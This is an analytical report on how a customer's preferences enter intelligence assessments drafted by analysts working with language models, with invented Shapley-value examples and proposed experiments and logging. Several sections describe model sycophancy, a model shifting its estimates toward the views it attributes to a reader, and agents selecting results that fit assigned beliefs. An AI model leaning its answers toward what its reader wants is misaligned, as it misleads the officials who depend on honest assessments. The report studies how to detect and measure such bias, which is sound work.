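# Finding where a customer's preferences enter analysis produced by people and AI together

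## How an assessment can lean toward its customer when people and AI write it together

An intelligence assessment is a paper in which analysts tell a government what they think is happening somewhere it cannot observe for itself, how sure they are, and what may follow. *AI and expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decisionmakers hand the work of sensing the world and making sense of it to a service. The customer is the official or body the analysts write for, such as a president or a military planner. Customers cannot easily check the work, since they delegated it because they lacked the means to do it themselves. The analysts depend on the customer for attention, budgets and sometimes their jobs.

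Customers often have a view on the answer before they ask the question, and analysts often know what it is. Anticipatory conformity means adjusting an assessment to fit what its authors expect the customer to want, without being told to. They can do this without lying or even consciously choosing to. An analyst who knows that a minister has staked her reputation on one answer may check the evidence against it more carefully than the evidence for it, and believe he is being thorough.

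The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined the problem for the Pentagon in *Has Trust in the U.S. Intelligence Community Eroded?* According to The Intercept, the study found that policymakers most often bring bias into assessments because they want to minimise the appearance of dissent, while the agencies tend to introduce it through self-censorship. Analysts wanted to avoid conflict, and their agencies wanted policymakers' good opinion so that they would stay relevant. RAND found examples under presidents of both parties. The study drew on existing literature and interviews with eleven former officials, but Verdict's *Who Trusts the Intelligence Community* (2024), a lawyer's critical review, complained that the interviews added nothing new. Such recollections are good evidence that self-censorship happens, but they don't reliably show how often.

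Analysts can censor themselves by not writing about an issue at all. The RAND study cites John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who used the phrase "politicization by omission" for an Obama-era practice of leaving issues out of regular updates or assessments because the results might displease superiors. A reader who checks every line of such a paper will find each one sound, because the problem is what was left out. Gentry refers to superiors rather than customers, which matters because a preference can reach an analyst through a chain of managers, each guessing what the next one wants.

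There are few figures on how often analysis leans toward a customer. In a 2015 survey at US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, more than 65 per cent of respondents believed that someone had suppressed or distorted their analysis. But that figure combines politicization, editorial disagreement and conflicts with the command's existing line, so the share that concerns deference to a customer is unknown.

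### Orders, questions and conformity

An explicit order is easier to recognise. Julia Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, describes one she received as a CIA analyst in Baghdad in March 2005. A general sat down at her laptop, changed "minimal progress" to "progress", deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the result for his call with the president, which she did.

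In 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments, concluded that the Venezuelan government had not directed the gang Tren de Aragua to enter the United States, which undercut the administration's legal case for deportations. According to Just Security's *Trump Administration Politicized Intelligence*, internal emails later showed that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told the council's leaders to revise the paper so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. The revised version softened the language but kept the judgement. Gabbard then fired the council's acting chair and his deputy.

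Curlee thinks direct manipulation may be both the rarest and the most visible form of politicization. What she calls indirect politicization is closer to the present subject. The customer gives no order but signals the desired answer through repeated requests, the choice of questions, and who gets access. Her example is the pressure that the Nixon and Ford administrations put on estimates of the Soviet strategic arsenal in the 1970s. She calls this form probably the hardest to prove, because analysts who bend can tell themselves that the other side persuaded them. Her term describes what the customer does, whereas anticipatory conformity describes what the authors do and can occur without any signal. An analyst can conform to a preference he read about in a newspaper, or to one the customer does not hold.

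Analysts are still supposed to respond to their customers. Curlee uses scholar Mark Lowenthal's image of a semipermeable membrane between analysis and policy. Questions and information cross it freely, but politicization punctures it when an analyst argues for a policy or a policymaker intervenes to change a conclusion. The profession has debated for decades how close analysts should be to policymakers. Sherman Kent, who founded modern American analysis, wanted distance to protect objectivity, while Robert Gates warned that analysis remote from policymakers' questions would go unread. Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive, writes in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that analysts follow the questions policymakers ask, so a politically sensitive subject is not by itself evidence of bias.

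A workable rule is that responding to a customer may change an assessment's subject, length and timing, but the same evidence should still lead to the same conclusion with the same confidence. If a customer has just met the foreign minister of the country in question and passes on what he said, the analysts have new evidence and may change their minds without breaking the rule.

In this report, "bend" is the effect of conformity on an assessment. It is the difference between the assessment the customer receives and the one the same process would have produced if the customer's preference had been absent or unknown. Bend does not measure accuracy, so a bent assessment can be correct if the customer happens to be right, and an unbent one can be badly wrong.

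### How far AI has entered the work

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave an unusually public account of the agency's plans for AI. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported his statement that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report. In the coming years the agency plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' platforms. These would help draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, and flag trends for human analysts to review. Ellis said that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents.

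He also said that the coworkers would not do the analysts' thinking for them. That is hard to reconcile with having them draft key judgments, unless he meant only that a person must approve the drafts. A single tool that drafts, edits and checks the analysis against the standards would also work at three points in the process.

Accounts of the first AI-generated report differ on how much people were involved. Defense One attributes to Ellis only the statement that the agency used AI to generate it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it was written with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". None of the three gives the report's subject or says who, if anyone, reviewed it. Even if the AI wrote the report autonomously, somebody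 chose the task and configured the system, so a human preference could still have influenced it.

The pace has not slowed since. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe as saying that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology and has to move fast.

### From the question to the finished paper

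Suppose a foreign state says it closed a weapons programme ten years ago, and an agency must assess whether the programme is active. The evidence is mixed. Satellite photographs show new vehicles at an old test site. The state has bought equipment that would suit a weapons programme or a fertiliser plant equally well. One human source says work has resumed, but an intercepted budget contains no money for it. The customer, a national security adviser, has said on television that the programme is running again, and everyone involved in the assessment has seen the interview. An analyst writes the assessment with the help of a large language model. The work has seven stages, and the adviser's view could influence any of them.

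An assessment can start to lean toward its customer when the question is chosen. "How soon could the programme produce a weapon?" assumes that the programme is active, while "Is the programme active?" leaves that open. Leaving a question out can also tilt the assessment, for example if nobody commissions a paper on the fertiliser industry. In a textbook passage, Pherson and Pherson describe officials tasking analysts to produce work that will support their policies as a top-down form of politicization. In the Venezuelan case, Curlee, who passed the White House's request on to the council, writes that the wording of the question almost exactly matched the condition for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The council answered no, which shows that a leaning question does not always produce the desired answer.

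The analyst then types a request, or query, into the model. An analyst with the television interview in mind may ask for "the evidence that the programme has resumed", and the model will supply that evidence and leave out the budget. A loaded query is one whose wording presupposes or favours one answer, whether or not the analyst intended it.

Besides the query, the model works from instructions and documents, including the text an organisation writes in advance to govern every answer and the files the analyst attaches. The instructions may describe the reader and her concerns. The analyst may attach the human source's report but forget the budget, which makes the model's answer lopsided however well it reasons.

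A model given the same query and files may also write that the programme is "likely" active when the evidence supports only "possibly", because something in its instructions or training biases it toward the adviser's view.

Models seldom give the same answer twice, so the analyst may ask several times and choose one of the drafts. If three of five drafts use "possibly" and two use "likely", the analyst might send forward a "likely" draft because the customer will prefer it. The paper then leans toward the customer even though no one has edited the draft.

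During editing, the analyst rewrites the chosen draft in the agency's style. Knowing the customer's preference can lead the analyst to move the budget from the second paragraph to a footnote, cut the sentence about fertiliser, or replace "possibly" with "probably" in the name of crispness.

The last stage is supervisory review, in which a senior officer decides whether the paper may go out, perhaps using a second model to check the draft against the tradecraft standards. The officer can conform to the customer's preferences without changing the draft, by passing a welcome conclusion at the first reading but asking three times for better sourcing when the conclusion is unwelcome. Each of those requests may be reasonable. The lean is the difference between the two standards of proof, and only someone who can compare how several papers were treated can see it.

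In practice, work often returns to earlier stages. A reviewer's comment sends the analyst back to the model with a new query, and an analyst who remembers last month's review will word this month's query with it in mind. According to O'Neill, people with such experience come to hedge, narrow what they will assess with confidence, and avoid judgements likely to bring trouble. An analyst may therefore change the wording at one stage because of what they learned at another. A stage is an entry point if removing the customer's preference there, with all else held fixed, would change the final paper.

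### Why the model itself may lean

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer toward the views or wishes that cues suggest its user or reader has. The term doesn't imply ambition or fear. A model has no career to protect, but its context or training can still make it lean toward a customer.

A model's context is all the material it receives along with the request. If the standing instructions include a statement that the paper is for an adviser who has called the programme active, the answer may shift toward "active". If that statement caused the shift, removing it and changing nothing else will make the shift disappear.

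Training can make a language model lean toward a customer whom nobody has mentioned. Developers commonly adjust a model by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer, and people tend to like agreement, so the model may develop a general habit of agreeing. An analyst who has absorbed the customer's view passes it on in the wording of his queries, and the model can then favor that view without any information about the customer.

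A lean that comes from training may also appear without any cue. If the model's training text contains hundreds of speeches and news stories that repeat the official claim, that claim may be its default answer. Something similar could happen to a model that an agency has trained further on its own past reports, because those reports passed review and the model would learn what passes. This is not strictly sycophancy, since the model attributes no view to anyone, but the result looks the same, and deleting the adviser's name from the instructions would not remove the lean.

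### Which way the bias runs

In the United States, officials and their critics now publicly accuse each other of letting politics into intelligence analysis. On 20 February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 CIA reports from the past decade. In CIA (2026), the agency said that they fell short of tradecraft standards and "failed to be independent of political consideration". The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of several hundred, and an internal review under Ellis agreed. The agency published three of them in redacted form, on women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. Most of the others concerned diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a New York Times account relayed in News' *CIA retracts or revises 19 intelligence assessments* (2026).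 An unnamed senior official said that the topics were inappropriate for the agency and that some of the reports relied on biased sources, according to the Washington Post, as cited in The Independent's *Trump’s CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports*. Former officials disagreed. O'Neill read the three published reports and found clear judgements, cited reporting and no advice on policy. Curlee, who worked on the National Security Council staff under both Biden and Trump, wrote in July that Ratcliffe had offered no evidence for the charge. She grouped the withdrawals with dismissals and revoked security clearances that, in her view, teach analysts which conclusions are safe. She concedes that Ratcliffe's earlier review of the 2016 assessment on Russian election interference found real faults, including a compressed timetable and the use of a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. The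 administration maintains that it is restoring objectivity.

There is some weak evidence from inside the workforce. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* quotes a press account of a voluntary survey of career employees who prepare material for the president, some of whom said they felt acute pressure to reach preferred outcomes. The results are not public, the number who replied is unclear, and people who feel pressured have more reason than others to answer.

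Gentry's phrase about omission served above as evidence of deference to those in power, but in *The cultural politicization of intelligence* he argues that the deeper problem is an ideology that the Obama and Biden administrations planted in the agencies' culture. He says it still shapes analysis because those who share it believe it is true. He admits that there is less information about its effect on the quality of assessments, and offers one clear case, the habit of writing "violent extremism" without mentioning Islam. In *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, Betts judges that abuses on the Trump side far outweigh lapses by intelligence officers, but he expects neither camp to accept evidence from the other.

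The contraceptives report doesn't fit either story well. It appeared in July 2020, under Trump, so any lean in it is unlikely to come from a wish to please the sitting president, although a paper has many customers below the president. Anyone looking for a lean therefore first has to identify whose preference might have caused it. When a model helps write the report, more than one preference may be involved, since a model trained on an agency's old reports could lean toward the last administration while the analyst who edits its draft leans toward the current one.

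## What it means for a preference to enter at one stage

Suppose the national security adviser receives a paper that puts the chance of an active weapons programme at 70 per cent, and that its writers would have put it at 40 had they not known her view. Each of them will have a theory about where the extra 30 points came from, and there is reason to distrust all of these theories. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval battle game in which two AI advisers recommended, once a minute, how many aircraft to send on the attack and how many to keep for defence. After a bad game, the players often failed to identify the decisions that had lost it. They tended to blame one of the advisers, and then revised choices that had little to do with the result. The players were video gamers aged 18 to 39, not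 intelligence analysts, but they had a score to learn from. Analysts may wait years to find out whether an assessment was right, and even then they won't know whether the customer's view shifted it.

A more useful question is what the paper would have contained if one stage had gone differently, because we can sometimes answer it with an experiment or a replay.

### Defining an entry point

We can treat the final assessment as a function of five inputs, one for each stage: query, model output, selection, editing and review. An input is 1 if the customer's preference influences that stage and 0 if it doesn't. The evidence, the question and everyone's competence stay the same. If v is the probability stated in the assessment, the bend is v for the process as it actually ran minus v(0,0,0,0,0), its value when the preference influences no stage. An entry point is a stage where changing the input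 from 1 to 0, with everything else held fixed, changes v.

The stated probability is convenient because one can subtract it, but the definition works equally well for a confidence level, or for whether the text mentions the intercepted budget at all. The choice of measure matters because a paper's probability can stay at 40 per cent while the budget moves to a footnote, and anyone who compares only probabilities will miss that change.

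A stage set to 0 is neutral but still does its job. A neutral query uses wording fixed beforehand, such as "Is the programme active?" A neutral model's instructions omit who the customer is and what she thinks. Neutral selection might mean drawing one of the drafts at random, and a neutral editor is a competent one who hasn't heard about the interview. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of ways to find which steps in an AI agent's work mattered, uses one formula for deleting, replacing and neutralising a step, which is the value of the original run minus the value of a rerun without that step. The three are not interchangeable for tracing a preference, because deleting the editing stage removes the editor's corrections along with the editor's lean, and telling the editor that the adviser thinks the programme is dead replaces one preference with another.

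*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures in AI agents, comes close to the definition needed here. It treats a step as responsible if replacing it and rerunning everything after it turns a failure into a success. A model proposes several small corrections to the step, and only one has to work. Rerunning the later steps is right, but the test is too loose here, because a good enough correction at a late step can fix a run that went wrong much earlier. For example, if the correction had an editor cut 70 per cent back to 40, the editing step would count as responsible whatever had produced the 70. To identify an entry point, the replacement must be the same stage doing the same work without the preference.

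Holding everything else fixed means that each later stage responds to the material it receives in the same way, including any lean it has. The later text can still change, since a different query produces different drafts and gives the editor different sentences to edit. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a problem this creates. Rerunning an early step also reruns every random step after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem to have an effect merely because the decisive later step came out differently the second time. When a model's answers vary, the remedy is to rerun the stage many times with the preference removed and equally often with it left in, then compare the averages.

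The definition misses cases where one stage backs up another. Suppose the editor changes "possibly" to "likely" to suit the adviser, and the reviewer would have made the same change if the editor had not. Neutralising either stage alone leaves "likely" in the paper, so neither is an entry point, although the adviser's preference clearly changed the wording. Only neutralising both at once reveals the effect. Testing stages one at a time and finding no entry point therefore does not show that preferences left the paper unchanged.

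### Introducing, amplifying and failing to correct

A customer's preference enters at a stage if bias at that stage is enough to skew the analysis while every other stage is neutral. An analyst can cause this skew alone by asking for "the evidence that the programme has resumed."

A stage amplifies a bias when it enlarges one that began elsewhere, and it can do this with or without regard for what the customer wants. An analyst who picks the draft the customer would like most out of five will end up with a more favourable one if a loaded query has already made some of them more favourable. A house style that removes hedges can turn a slight bias into a firm one in either direction, and the person applying it may not know what the customer wants. Applying that style isn't an entry point, because it involves no preference to neutralise, but it can still do a lot of damage.

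Failing to correct is the hardest to classify. Suppose a paper gives an estimate of 70 per cent. A neutral reviewer would have sent it back, and it would have returned at 55, but a reviewer who has seen the interview approves it. Both would approve a paper that said 40. The second reviewer's lean adds 15 points to a paper that is already slanted and nothing to one that isn't, so review is an entry point even though the slant began earlier. If the neutral reviewer would also have approved the 70, through haste or ignorance, the failure has nothing to do with the customer. Hiding her views from reviewers would not fix it, and an agency would have to find better reviewers or give them more time.

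### Thirty points and three stages

The following figures are invented. The analyst can favour the adviser at three stages: framing (F), by slanting the query; selection (S), by preferring drafts the adviser would welcome; and editing (E), by preferring wording the adviser would welcome. The reviewer is neutral, and in every row the model has access to the customer's identity.

| Stages that lean | Stated probability that the programme is active |
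|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| F | 50% |
| S | 46% |
| E | 45% |
| F and S | 62% |
| F and E | 56% |
| S and E | 50% |
| F, S and E | 70% |

The human stages raise the figure by 30 points, from 40 to 70. One way to divide this increase among them is to start from the full process and neutralise one stage at a time. The figure falls by 20 points without the loaded query, by 14 without favourable selection and by 8 without favourable editing. These effects add up to 42 points, which is more than the total increase. Another way is to start from the neutral process and introduce the preference at one stage at a time. This gives increases of 10, 6 and 5 points, which add up to only 21.

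Both calculations are correct. The 20 is what a manager would gain today by fixing only the queries, and the 10 is the effect a loaded query would have in an office where everyone else was neutral. They differ because the stages interact. If the effects of framing and selection simply added up, the two together would give 56 per cent. They give 62, an interaction of 6 points, because the loaded query supplies more high drafts for the analyst to choose from. The interaction is 1 point for framing and editing, and minus 1 for selection and editing, since a draft chosen for its welcome wording leaves a little less for the editor to do. All three stages together produce 3 points more than the single effects and the pairs account for. The interactions total 9 points, which is the gap between 21 and 30. Adding up the effects of removing each stage from the full process counts each pair's interaction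 twice and the three-way interaction three times, which gives 42.

*Causal Agent Replay* considers an extreme case, a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. Measuring each step's effect with the other held wrong makes each look fully responsible, so the effects sum to about 2, although the total is 1. Resampling the other step instead makes each look irrelevant, so the effects sum to about 0.

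### Averaging over the orders

One could also let the preferences enter one stage at a time, first in framing, then in selection as well, then in editing. The contributions are then 10, 12 and 8, which do add up to 30, but a different order gives different numbers. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) addresses the same problem in datasets whose causal mechanisms have changed, where each mechanism's share depends on the order in which the mechanisms are replaced. It uses the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players. Each player's value is the average, over every possible order, of what that player adds on joining. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) also uses the Shapley value because dependence on order "introduces arbitrariness".

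Three stages have six orders.

| Order in which stages begin to lean | F adds | S adds | E adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, S, E | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| F, E, S | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| S, F, E | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| S, E, F | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| E, F, S | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| E, S, F | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| **Average** | **14.5** | **9.5** | **6.0** |

Every row sums to 30, so the averages do too. In general, for n stages, the share of stage i is

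φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ],

where the sum runs over every group T of the other stages, |T| is the number of stages in the group, and v(T) is the stated probability when exactly those stages lean. With three stages the weights are one third for joining nobody, one sixth for joining each single stage, and one third for joining both of the others. Framing's share is therefore 10/3 + 16/6 + 11/6 + 20/3 = 14.5.

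The calculation needs a figure for every combination of stages. Three stages have eight combinations, and each added stage doubles the number.

So far the example has assigned no share of the bend to the model. Suppose that with all the human stages neutral, someone deletes the customer's identity from the model's instructions and the figure falls from 40 to 36. The whole bend is then 34 points, from 36 to 70. The model's lean accounts for 4 of them when it is added first, but that is not necessarily its full share, because the other 30 points all arose while the model's instructions identified the customer. If deleting her identity while the people still leaned brought the figure from 70 down to 60, the model would account for 10 points there, 6 of them through interaction with what the people did. A fair division among the four stages needs the seven combinations that the example leaves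 out, in which at least one person leans and the model's instructions omit the customer's identity.

### What the division settles

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) restates an older theorem that the Shapley value is the only method that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Contributors who make the same difference in every combination must get the same share. A contributor's share must depend only on the differences it makes, and must not shrink when those differences grow. Someone who accepts all three conditions has to accept shares of 14.5, 9.5 and 6.0.

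The division still adds no information to the eight figures in the first table. Framing's 14.5 points are the 10 it adds alone, plus half of its 6-point interaction with selection, half of its 1-point interaction with editing, and a third of the 3-point interaction among all three. No experiment could show that the halves and thirds are right, because they come from the condition of equal treatment. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows how much the shares depend on that condition, using a function that multiplies three inputs, each equal to 1. The Shapley value gives each input a third. Taking the inputs in one fixed order gives the last one everything and the others nothing, yet this method also satisfies several of the other usual axioms, including the one that makes the shares add up to the total.

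Splitting a joint effect evenly looks especially doubtful when the stages have a natural sequence, since the query came first and the editor only worked on what it led to. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues for using causal knowledge of this kind, and *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) describes weightings that favour either root causes or immediate ones. But what a weighting favours depends on how the stages interact. In the 2023 paper's example, one of two identical variables causes the other. They duplicate each other, so whichever is added first gets the credit. The stages in the example here mostly reinforce each other, so the last one added gets the extra effect. Adding them in their natural order gives framing 10, selection 12 and editing 8, which puts the root cause second. The reverse order gives framing 20 and the others 5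 each. Averaging over all orders at least avoids a choice whose effect nobody can state in advance. The orders in the table are those in which an investigator switches the leans on, not orders of work, and an editor can lean even if nobody before him did.

Another objection concerns the starting point. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) discusses an example from Sundararajan and Najmi in which a function adds two inputs, both equal to 2. The function treats the inputs alike, but they get different shares if one is usually lower than the other. Sundararajan and Najmi call this a violation of symmetry. The paper's reply is that the input further from its usual value contributes more to an unusual result. That seems right, and it means that how a bend is divided among stages depends on the baseline. If an agency's standard query template already leans toward the official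 line, and the investigator treats the template as neutral, the framing share will come out too small because the baseline already includes part of the lean. Whoever runs the comparison should write down what neutral means at each stage before seeing any results.

The shares also make a poor basis for rewards and penalties. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that a person who improves their conduct can receive a larger share of the blame, even if everyone else's conduct stays the same. This would happen in the example if the editor were replaced by one who pulls low drafts up sharply but hardly changes high ones, so that the figure is 55 with E alone, 57 with F and E, 55 with S and E, and 69 with all three. The delivered paper would be one point less bent than before, yet the editor's share would rise from 6 to 10, because the calculation includes what the editor would have done to drafts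 that never reached him. The share is informative about the editor, but an office that used it to set fines would punish an improvement.

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare several methods, including one they call marginal contribution, which corresponds here to removing one stage at a time. They note that it can assign a group more blame than there is inefficiency to explain. In the example, it likewise assigns 42 points when there are only 30 to explain. The Banzhaf index weights every combination of stages equally, instead of every order. It gives 14.25, 9.25 and 5.75 in the example, which leaves 0.75 points unassigned.

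A more radical criticism is that the 30 points cannot be divided among the stages at all. Northcott, in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports a widely accepted view that genes and environment are too entangled in any single case for either to be credited with a trait, though across a population one may be responsible for more of the variation. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, recount a similar argument by the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the way the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient has a definite portion of it. The criticism is correct about the 9 points of interaction. But the other 21 points appear when stages lean one at a time, and neutralising a given stage in a given process has a definite effect, however tangled the process. The criticism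 therefore counts against the claim that selection "really" contributed 9.5 points, but not against identifying the stages where preferences enter.

Researchers studying AI agents have been similarly cautious. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which traces the losses of automated financial agents, uses the Shapley value only to divide the effect of infrastructure faults among individual messages. It also cites an argument that failures involving several agents often have more than one plausible attribution, and that treating one as uniquely correct is an artefact of how people build benchmarks. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that responsibility scores may rank causes by relevance even if the numbers themselves mean nothing. In the example, framing ranks first and editing last whether one removes stages, adds them or averages, and an investigator can report that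 ranking with some confidence. The exception is the natural order, which puts selection ahead of framing.

### Causal share and blame

Even an undisputed causal share would not determine how much anyone was to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern build on a definition in which blame depends on how much the agent believed a different action would have lowered the chance of the bad outcome, and how much more he believed it would have required him to sacrifice. For one person the formula is δ × (N − c)/N, where δ is the reduction in that chance, c is the extra sacrifice, and N sets how heavily sacrifice counts. If the agent believed that nothing he did could matter, δ is zero and so is the blame. If he believed he could have prevented the outcome only by giving up his life, c is very large, which reduces the blame.

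They also use the Shapley value, but to divide a group's blame. In their example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that needs four votes. Two of the members who voted no share the same beliefs about their colleagues, but changing her vote would have cost one of them 2,000 units and the other only 500. Although their votes counted equally, the first has a blameworthiness of 0.073 and the second 0.120. The figure for the whole committee is 0.390 in both cases.

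Two editors might each add 6 points to a paper. One is on probation and has seen a colleague lose his job over an unwelcome finding, while the other is close to retirement and has nothing to fear. Their causal shares are equal, but most people would judge them differently. An analyst who copied a loaded query from a template without noticing the wording may have the largest share and deserve the least blame. The model's 4 points may trace back to whoever wrote the customer's name into its standing instructions.

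Blame also need not add up to a fixed total. Friedenberg and Halpern require individual blame to sum to the group's, but they acknowledge that Cooper would probably reject that condition. It should be rejected here because if an analyst deliberately loads a query and a reviewer deliberately lets the result through, discovering the reviewer's part does not excuse the analyst. There are also formal alternatives to the Shapley value. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places it beside logics that define responsibility by what an agent was able to bring about. Those logics would hold a reviewer responsible if he could have stopped the paper, even if he favored no one. Courts' rules for sharing liability weigh other considerations as well.

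### Replaying the model and testing the analysts

To fill in the first table for a real paper, an investigator would need to run the process eight times. This is feasible for the model's part, because a model has no memory of a previous run unless someone includes it in the context. The investigator can restore the instructions and files, remove the customer's name, and sample as many answers as the budget allows. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes a similar method for teams of AI agents, called C3, which fixes everything up to one agent's decision and then samples alternatives to that decision.

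*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) shows what this kind of replay can measure. The researchers gave AI agents the same data and the same question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and changed only a short paragraph stating what the agent believed. They ran 20 agents for each belief. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then reported one of the hundred. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged over the next nine, which the researchers attribute to exploration. The reported results differed even more than the last round's averages, and the researchers attribute this additional gap to selection. This method separates the two effects in a fixed order, with exploration first. To test whether they interact, one could have an agent with one belief choose from the hundred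 analyses fitted by an agent with the opposite belief. The experiment used assigned beliefs, with no customer, and did not test human analysts. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. The researchers also caution that exact replication becomes harder as developers update their models, so the quality of a replay depends on the investigator's access to the version that did the original work.

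An analyst can't start over in the same way, because she can't forget the interview. If she writes the assessment again, she remembers the first version and any discussion it caused, and she probably knows by now that somebody is looking for a lean. What she would have written without seeing the interview has to be estimated from other analysts who hadn't seen it. That estimate describes what people like her do on average, so it can't prove that the interview changed what she herself wrote in this particular paper.

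That calls for an experiment set up before anyone starts writing. The experimenters give every analyst the same evidence and the same question about the programme, and tell a random half of them what the adviser hopes to hear. Independently of that, they assign each analyst a loaded or neutral query that the experimenters wrote. Every analyst uses the same model with the same instructions, chooses among its drafts, edits one, and states a probability. Because the experimenters control the query, knowing what the adviser hopes to hear can affect the analysis only through how the analysts select and edit drafts.

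With the invented figures, analysts with neither the knowledge nor a loaded query would average 40 per cent. Either one alone would raise the average to 50, and both together would raise it to 70. The main effect of knowledge is its average effect across the two kinds of query. Knowledge adds 10 points with a neutral query and 20 with a loaded one, so its main effect is 15 points. The main effect of the query is also 15 points. The interaction is the difference between 20 and 10, which is 10 points.

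Suppose analysts in the same group typically differ with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the experimenters want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. For a main effect of 10 points, the number needed in each of the four groups is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 10² ≈ 18,

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent. That makes 72 analysts. A main effect compares half of all the analysts with the other half. An interaction is a difference between two differences, which makes its variance four times as large, so detecting one of 10 points takes about 71 analysts in each group, or 284 altogether. An agency that ran the experiment with 18 per group would miss a 10-point interaction about seven times in ten, and it might then wrongly conclude that loaded queries and obliging analysts do not make each other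 worse. At the price that Miao and colleagues report, 284 runs of an AI agent would cost less than $500. Finding 284 analysts with time to spare is another matter.

The design has limits that adding more analysts would not fix. Nobody's career depends on the result, so the experiment probably understates the pressure analysts feel at work. Analysts who are told nothing may still guess the adviser's view. Because the experimenters write the queries, the experiment can show the effect of a loaded query, but not how often knowing the customer leads analysts to write one. Letting a separate group of analysts write their own queries could show that.

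Separating selection from editing requires different people to do the two jobs, so that someone who knows the adviser's view can pass a draft to someone who doesn't. This doubles the number of groups to eight but doesn't raise the total number of assessments, because each comparison can pool the groups that differ only in the third factor. The exception is the three-way interaction, which is 3 points in the example and would take more than 12,000 assessments to detect under the same assumptions.

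## Which records to keep, and what can be concluded without them

An agency can plan an experiment in advance, but an inspector examining a finished paper has only the records its writers left. In practice, whoever configures the system decides which records it keeps, and so what an inspector can find out, usually long before anyone suspects that the analysis favors the customer's preferences.

### What each stage should leave behind

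To test every stage of the weapons-programme paper, an investigator would need these records:

- For the question, the request as the customer sent it, and any rewording on its way to the analyst.
- For the query, the exact text of every request to the model, in order and with times, including those the analyst gave up on.
- For the model's output, the standing instructions, the documents supplied, the exact version of the model, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much its answers vary.
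- For selection, every output, including the discarded ones, and the name of whoever chose among them.
- For editing, each successive version with its author and time.
- For review, the reviewer's comments and the number of times the paper went back, with the same figures for comparable papers.
- For everyone involved, what they knew of the customer's wishes, and when they learned it.

Five drafts of 2,000 words take up only about 60 kilobytes, so they are easy to store. For the model's part of the work, the log has to contain the text that the model actually received. A list of file names and a product name is not enough, because a system may cut off a long document or retrieve only some passages from it.

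No software captures what people knew about the customer. An agency could ask everyone to note, before drafting starts, what they have heard about the customer's view and from whom. People will leave things out, but their notes will be more reliable than what they recall once a dispute has begun. Dates alone can sometimes rule out a cause. If the analyst changed "possibly" to "likely" on Tuesday and the adviser gave her interview on Wednesday, the interview did not cause the change, though a rumour of her view might have.

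### What each level of access allows

Investigators rarely get all of this. In the table below, each row adds records to the rows above it.

| Access | What an investigator may conclude | What an investigator may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Final text only | The paper claims more than its cited evidence supports. Across many papers, conclusions follow customers' known views. | That this paper is bent, that a particular stage bent it, or that a model wrote any given passage |
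| Plus queries, instructions and supplied documents | A query presupposed an answer, the instructions described the customer, or the analyst left out a document. | That any of this changed the model's answer |
| Plus all outputs | The chosen draft was typical or unusual among the drafts, and the final text departs from it by a known amount. | That the drafts lean because of the model rather than the query, or that a particular person made the later changes |
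| Plus edit history | A named person made each change at a known time, before or after learning the customer's view. | That a neutral editor would have treated the same draft differently |
| Plus the ability to rerun the model | Changing the query, the instructions or a document shifts the model's answers by a measurable average amount. | That the same people would have acted differently without knowing the customer's view |

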